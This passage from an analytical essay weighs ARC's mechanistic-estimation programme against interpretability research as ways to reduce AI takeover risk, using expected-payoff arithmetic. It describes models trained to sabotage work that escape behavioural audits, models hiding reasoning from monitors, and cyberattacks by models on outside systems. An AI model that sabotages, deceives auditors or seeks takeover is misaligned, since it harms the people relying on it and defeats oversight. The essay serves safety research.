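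The precise goal already exists, at least for numerical estimates. ARC aimed to match random sampling, and that target led to its method for random networks. Wu and Hilton's definition of low-probability estimation has also given other researchers a task for comparing new methods. It's less clear that the goal has guided interpretability more widely. AlgZoo, by contrast, provides a set of tiny networks that show how far current explanations fall short.

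ARC's measure also gives credit for partial progress, whereas the strict tests score every current technique at zero. Any estimate, however crude, has an error and uses some amount of compute. For example, AlgZoo's 432-parameter network picks one of ten positions and is right 95.3% of the time. Before any analysis, a mechanistic estimate might put its accuracy at 10%, which is off by 85 percentage points. Assuming that the network works as well as ARC's hand-built version gives 99%, which is off by 3.7 points, so the measured error falls 23-fold.

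But sampling reaches a typical error of 3.7 points with about 33 runs of the network, so nobody would use the improved estimate in practice. The score rises steadily as the estimate improves, but the estimate has almost no practical value until it beats sampling. For rare events, sampling usually returns zero, so even an estimate within a factor of ten would be informative. This is why ARC expects that partial success at low-probability estimation "could result in pragmatic wins". Its results on random networks support this hope, but it has no comparable result for a trained network of practical size.

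### Training against an estimate

The largest benefit ARC hopes for is a new way to train models. Ordinary training lowers a network's average loss, or error score, on sampled examples. In what *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* calls mechanistic training, developers would instead deduce an estimate of the average loss from the weights and train the network to lower that estimate.

Suppose a dangerous event happens once in a billion examples and has a loss of a billion. It adds 1 to the average loss, which could be a large part of the total. A training run with ten million examples has only a 1% chance of including the event, so the event would most likely have no effect on ordinary training. A mechanistic estimate that covered the event would include it at every training step. Even if the estimate were always ten times too low, the event would add 0.1, and training would still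 push the weights in the right direction. If the estimator missed the mechanism behind the event entirely, the event would add nothing to the estimate, and training would not push the weights to remove that mechanism.

ARC thinks this could change which models training produces, even if it took as much computation as ordinary training. The network might give up some accuracy on common inputs to avoid the rare event.

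So far, researchers have only a proof of concept, which ARC calls mechanistic distillation. A small network learned to imitate a larger random one, slightly less efficiently than with ordinary training. The estimate could be used for training because it is a formula whose value changes smoothly with the weights. The experiment didn't involve a rare dangerous event, so it is still a prediction that mechanistic training would remove one.

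Matolcsi sees promise in a simpler version of ARC's plan to train against a red team's input distributions. Developers could train the model to lower the estimate without trusting it as a real probability. He thinks experiments with "radically" simpler tools than ARC envisions could be fairly useful, even if they only improved on current adversarial training.

He is more doubtful about the red team's part. It is hard to describe a complicated distribution in which every example looks realistic. The red team would also have to suspect that the model might misbehave on that distribution without being able to identify a single input that would cause it to.

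### What a missing mechanism does to the result

Suppose a model has two independent mechanisms that lead to sabotage, one active once in a million requests and the other once in a trillion. An interpretability researcher who finds only the rarer one has still found a serious problem, but an estimate based on that mechanism alone would be 10^-12, about a million times too low. Partial interpretability therefore seems much more valuable than partial estimation.

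The difference depends mainly on how people use the result. The estimate is still a valid lower bound, so it can warn of a problem just as a circuit can. An interpretability researcher who found neither mechanism could not conclude that the model is safe, and neither could a researcher whose estimator returned zero. Partial progress seems more useful in interpretability because people mostly use interpretability to look for problems, whereas ARC wants a total that it can reduce to an acceptable level through training.

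One disadvantage of a bare number is that it doesn't show what it leaves out, whereas the error nodes in Lindsey and colleagues' circuit diagrams at least mark where something is missing. But measures of how much an explanation covers can mislead too. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, which used artificial data with known features, three of four leading sparse autoencoder designs accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7–9% of the features.

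Even a badly wrong estimate might help a developer choose the safer of two models, if the estimator is wrong by a similar factor for both. If their true failure rates are 10^-6 and 10^-9, and the estimator misses 99% of the risk in each, it returns 10^-8 and 10^-11, which are a hundred times too low but in the right order. However, a deceptive model is likely to cause errors that the other model doesn't. If the estimator misses almost all the risk in the first model and none in the second, it might return 10^-12 and 10^-9, and the developer would choose the model that fails a thousand times as often.

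There is modest evidence that flawed estimates can still be useful for comparison. After Wu and Hilton corrected each method's consistent errors, QLD's estimates predicted the true probabilities better than a constant guess did. But they compared the probabilities of different words from the same model, which is easier than comparing the risks of different models.

An experiment with ordinary behavioural tests shows more clearly what can go wrong. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) used an automated auditor to test and score the behaviour of five versions of a Claude model, three of which they had trained to sabotage work at Anthropic. The absolute scores had little meaning because they depended on an arbitrary and deliberately hostile mix of prompts, but the researchers could still compare the models with each other.

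The comparison identified only the most blatant of the three sabotaging versions. The other two had average scores similar to those of the harmless versions, probably because many minor oddities masked the sabotage. A human auditor classified all five correctly, mostly by reading the individual conversations with the highest scores. An estimator built for a narrow question about sabotage might avoid this averaging problem, but its users would have no conversations to read.

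Choosing a model by its rank adds a further risk. Suppose 20 versions of a model are equally dangerous, and the estimator detects the danger in 19 of them. The remaining version will have the lowest estimate, so a developer who trusts the ranking will release that one.

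## How the two research bets compare in expected payoff

Either programme's expected payoff depends on the value of complete success as well as partial results. ARC is betting mainly on complete success, and Christiano has published estimates of how likely that is and how much it would help. Interpretability researchers have published almost no comparable figures, so we lack the estimates needed to compare the two bets.

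### Christiano's figures in a formula

A backup plan pays off mainly if the usual methods fail. Its expected payoff is roughly

payoff = F × S × D + V.

- F is the probability that existing alignment methods fail.
- S is the probability that the programme succeeds in time.
- D is how far success would then lower the probability of an AI takeover, in percentage points.
- V is the value of everything else, including partial results, in the same units.

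In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano puts F, the probability of failure, at 20–30%. Failure means that at some point before AI is broadly superhuman, developers can't use existing methods to get competitive work out of an AI system without it taking over. He puts S, the probability of success, at about 10% for ARC's most ambitious goals. He expects ARC's work over the next few years to cut takeover risk by a couple of percent in relative terms, for example from 20% to 19.6%.

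He doesn't give D or V, but his other figures limit them. If F is 25%, S is 10% and the two are independent, there is a 2.5% chance that existing methods fail and ARC succeeds. For a payoff of 0.4, D then has to be 16 points if V is zero, and less if partial results are worth anything.

Several things keep D low even if success would be, as Christiano says, "transformative". Takeover isn't certain even if existing methods fail, because people might find another method or agree not to build the dangerous system. ARC's tools might not prevent every takeover, and someone might develop the same tools later without ARC's current work. If takeover would otherwise happen half the time, the tools would prevent two-thirds of takeovers, and half of ARC's chance of success depends on working now, then D is 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/2, or about 17 percentage points. These fractions are only illustrative, but they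 show that Christiano's total is compatible with a very large benefit from success.

F is also disputed. One commenter on Christiano's essay saw no deployed alignment technique with a real chance of scaling much further, and thought most current work amounted to adjusting training tasks. Christiano's later remarks could also support a higher F. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) reports in *Paul Christiano* that Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. F could still be 20–30% if the approaches fail for different reasons. For example, three independent approaches with a 40% chance each would give a 78% chance that at least one works. But Christiano expects many of these failures to be highly correlated, which would make F higher unless some approaches have close to even odds. Superintelligence may also be a harder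 test than broadly superhuman AI.

### How firm the 10% is

Christiano says ARC's success rests on two main bets. The first is that all computational phenomena have good explanations, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that explaining a phenomenon is not much harder than finding it, which he thinks is less than 50% likely. If the first were certain and the second had a 40% chance, the remaining work would need a 25% chance of succeeding for ARC's overall chance to be 10%. That work includes extending the methods to models trained on real data and answering questions that sampling can't, before AI makes ARC's researchers obsolete.

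The 10% doesn't cover everything the Alignment Research Center (ARC) needs. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* lists four required ingredients: mechanistic estimators, tools for finding structure during training, a way to handle real data, and a precise definition of the behaviour to reward. Christiano's list of ambitious goals covers roughly the first three, so D has to account for the fourth. If ARC had only an even chance of finding a usable definition, that alone would halve the expected benefit of reaching the other goals.

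Matolcsi reported in 2025 that ARC's researchers usually gave the ambitious plan a 10–20% chance of success, while he gave it about 0%. He acknowledged that this might sound overconfident, but said the stakes were so high that any larger number would have pushed him to work at ARC. His estimate is better read as strong disbelief than as a careful probability. It also predates ARC's current plan. When Christiano answered his objections in 2026, Matolcsi said he no longer followed the work closely enough to respond.

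The table keeps D at 16 points and V at zero, and changes one other factor at a time.

| Assumption | F | S | Payoff in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano's figures | 25% | 10% | 0.4 |
| Top of the range Matolcsi reported | 25% | 20% | 0.8 |
| A small allowance for Matolcsi being wrong | 25% | 1% | 0.04 |
| Existing methods very likely to fail | 90% | 10% | 1.4 |

Even the 0.04 figure would reduce the probability of a takeover by one in 2,500, which some people would consider worth a small team's time. If S is zero, only V is left. Matolcsi thought V was positive because the research might produce a useful technique by accident, much as interpretability research produced sparse autoencoders.

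Christiano leads ARC and was recruiting for it in the same essay where he gave his numbers. They could still be right, but nobody without a stake in ARC seems to have published an equally detailed estimate.

### What interpretability researchers have forecast

The most specific public target comes from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), he announced a goal for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also said he would bet strongly on a true "MRI for AI", able to diagnose problems even in very advanced systems, within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. He gave no probability for either.

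Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus mainly on fully understanding networks, but over the past year has moved substantially towards work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so developers need to monitor activations directly. Another is that Anthropic has had real incidents to investigate, including cyberattacks by models on people and systems outside the company.

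Anthropic has made some progress in using interpretability, though not towards full understanding. In May 2026, it promised to include interpretability findings in its assessments of new models' alignment. By October, it reported that all its recent system cards, the documents it publishes with new models, included interpretability evidence. It retired the broader goal that had contained this promise while it reconsidered which alignment goals to set. It is still unclear whether Anthropic will meet Amodei's 2027 target of "reliably" detecting "most" problems, which looks some way off judging by the AuditBench results.

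Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda in 2025, says Nanda's view of interpretability moved from a "low chance of incredibly big deal" to a "high chance of medium big deal". Nanda thought the most ambitious version would probably fail, because researchers were unlikely to reach a deep and reliable understanding of models before companies deployed human-level AI. He still thought a moderately reliable way of finding deceptive AI would be "incredibly helpful".

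Gao defends the ambitious version in *An ambitious vision for interpretability* but gives no probability either, and accepts that full understanding may be impossible. Christiano comes closest to giving a number. He considers ARC's approach "significantly more likely to pan out" than ambitious interpretability. If he means success on a similar scale and by a similar date, his figure for ambitious interpretability must be well below 10%. Gao would presumably dispute the ranking.

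### The number that decides the comparison

Pragmatic interpretability doesn't fit the backup formula well. Christiano counts it among existing methods, because its researchers mostly try to detect misalignment or to influence how models generalise from training. If existing methods fail, pragmatic interpretability will mostly have failed with them, although it might still give a warning that allows some extra time to respond.

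It could do more good in the other 70–80% of cases, where Christiano thinks existing methods could work in principle but developers might still lose control by applying them badly. He calls this one of the main arguments against working on a project like ARC.

We can extend the earlier illustration to pragmatic interpretability. If existing methods fail 25% of the time and takeover follows in half of those cases, those failures account for 12.5 points of Christiano's 20% takeover risk. The remaining 7.5 points come from cases where existing methods could have worked. If Nanda's "high chance" means an 80% chance of success, success would have to remove 0.5 of those 7.5 points, or one-fifteenth, to match ARC's expected reduction of 0.4 points.

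Nobody has said whether a "medium big deal" is larger or smaller than that. If it removed a fifth of the 7.5 points, the expected payoff would be 1.2 points, three times ARC's, but if it removed only a fiftieth, the payoff would be 0.12 points, less than a third of ARC's. Both readings of "medium" seem defensible, so we can't rank the two programmes from the published figures.

The totals also don't account for the resources each bet uses. Interpretability had hundreds of researchers by 2025, while ARC is much smaller. If interpretability has twenty times as many people, it would need a payoff of 8 points to match ARC's payoff per person, which is more than the 7.5 points available in this example. But someone choosing where to work should care about how much one more researcher would add, and the average payoff per person is a poor guide to that. According to Wiblin, Nanda thinks mechanistic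 interpretability, his own field, is probably too popular compared with other alignment research.

### Which bets would fail together

Christiano writes that ambitious interpretability is close enough to ARC's agenda that people should analyse it the same way. Both would fail if nobody could find good explanations of trained networks with reasonable resources, so backing both may be little safer than backing one.

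The benefit of pursuing both bets depends on whether they would fail for the same reasons. Suppose ARC's approach has a 10% chance of success and ambitious interpretability has a 5% chance, a guess that fits Christiano's ranking. If the two were independent, the chance that at least one succeeds would be 14.5%. If ambitious interpretability could succeed only when ARC's approach did, that chance would stay at 10%.

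Even if both bets share a requirement, the chance that at least one succeeds can stay well above 10%. Suppose there is a 40% chance that good explanations are findable. If they are, suppose ARC succeeds a quarter of the time and ambitious interpretability an eighth of the time, for unrelated reasons. The chance that at least one succeeds is then 13.75%, almost as high as if the two bets were fully independent. One could succeed without the other if, for instance, people couldn't follow explanations that ARC's algorithms could use, or if ARC never found a formal standard but people learned to read networks well enough.

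The other shared requirement is time. If both programmes fail mainly because superhuman AI arrives first, adding the second bet raises the chance of success much less. With a 12% chance of clearing all the shared obstacles and the same individual odds as before, the chance that at least one programme succeeds is only 10.8%.

By this reasoning, pragmatic interpretability complements ARC's work better, because it is most useful when existing methods can still work, while ARC's work is most useful when they can't. It could also give ARC more time to finish, since a warning from an interpretability tool might persuade developers to slow down. Christiano expects such delays to last months or years at best, and considers a four-year delay unlikely even after dramatic evidence of danger.

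### How soon anyone would know

Christiano wrote in August 2026 that if ARC's plan fails, ARC has a significant probability of finding out within 6 to 12 months, or by about August 2027. An early failure would free ARC's researchers for other work. Suppose the plan has a 50% chance of visibly failing within the year, and that this never happens to a plan that could succeed. If the plan has not visibly failed by the end of the year, its chance of success rises from 10% to 20%.

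ARC can test only the earlier steps of its plan within a year. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* says that continued failure to understand simple examples of learned structure would be "a huge red flag", but that ARC won't be able to test ways of defining good behaviour for years. A year could therefore be enough to reject the plan, but not nearly enough to confirm it.

Gao thinks ambitious interpretability has good feedback too, because researchers can measure how simple and faithful their circuits are. But he doesn't say what result would make him abandon the approach. Pragmatic researchers get answers fastest. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda's team recommends limiting open-ended exploration to about two weeks, then finding a proxy task to test the result.

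Fast answers matter more if there is little time. Patel reports that Christiano sees a one-in-three chance that, if nobody slows down, superintelligence able to overthrow the government will arrive within a year. If the chance stayed at one in three every year, the chance of getting through three years without such a system would be only about 30%. Most of Amodei's window for an "MRI for AI" would then come too late. Amodei (2026) now argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must slow the improvement of AI capabilities so that work on preventing risks can keep up.

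### How much of the work AI could do

Anthropic thinks it plausible that AI could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027. This would speed up alignment research, but also the capabilities research that sets its deadline. If capabilities research ran ten times faster for six months while alignment research stayed at its old speed, capabilities would gain five years of progress and alignment only six months.

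*Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* forecasts that most areas of capabilities research will become ten times faster before safety research does, mainly because their results are easier to score and they depend more on engineering than on new insights. The author spent about a week on the forecast and calls it highly uncertain.

Some alignment research is also easy to score, and AI already does well at it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents developed training methods against ten problems, including deception and flattery. The agents could test their ideas on public benchmarks. Their best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Starting the agents from human ideas didn't improve the results.

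ARC's work on estimators has a similar advantage, because a program can compare an estimate's error with that of sampling. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* calls this part of the work extremely parallelisable, since different people could handle different kinds of network. In August 2026, ARC was also hiring someone to lead its automation. But a definition of good behaviour, or a proposal for detecting outputs that look good for the wrong reasons, would be much harder to score.

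In interpretability, too, a computer can check some results, such as whether an agent found a planted objective or whether a circuit reproduces a model's output. It is harder to score whether an explanation gives a person real understanding. ARC does not need people to understand its explanations, so its core task may be easier to automate. This advantage is smaller if the hardest remaining problem is deciding what to estimate.

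### From a good estimate to a safe model

Christiano says that, after thinking about the problem for a very long time, he is confident that good explanations would solve the heart of alignment. He doesn't think this should be obvious, and he planned to write more about his reasons. The estimate of D, the benefit of success, therefore rests largely on an argument that readers can't yet check in full.

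Commenters on his essay questioned that argument. One pointed out that whether a model is aligned depends on the model, the situation and what people want. Following an instruction literally may be helpful in one case and negligent in another, and the facts that distinguish the cases may not be in the network. Even a perfect understanding of the computation wouldn't be enough to know which differences matter. The commenter accepted that mechanistic methods could give strong assurance about narrower questions, such as whether a system took an irreversible step without asking.

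This is a serious objection to the hope of making a model do what people want in general, but it weakens Christiano's payoff figure less, because that figure counts only takeovers. People can recognise many takeovers without settling every question about a user's intentions, although a formal test would still have to cover subtle takeovers.

Another commenter asked how ARC would tell whether a model's short-term behaviour leads to a catastrophe much later, and whether the plan would work for AI that keeps learning after release. ARC wants to build its explanation during training, so it would presumably have to keep updating that explanation as long as the weights kept changing. The commenter also warned that compact explanations of how a model performs a task might help developers build more capable models cheaply. That would leave every programme less time, and could make V negative even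 if ARC's research went well.

Interpretability researchers also have a problem left to solve. Amodei compares a future interpretability tool to a scan that a doctor uses to diagnose a disease, then repeats to see whether the treatment is working. Christiano worries that developers may detect misalignment but have no way to fix it.
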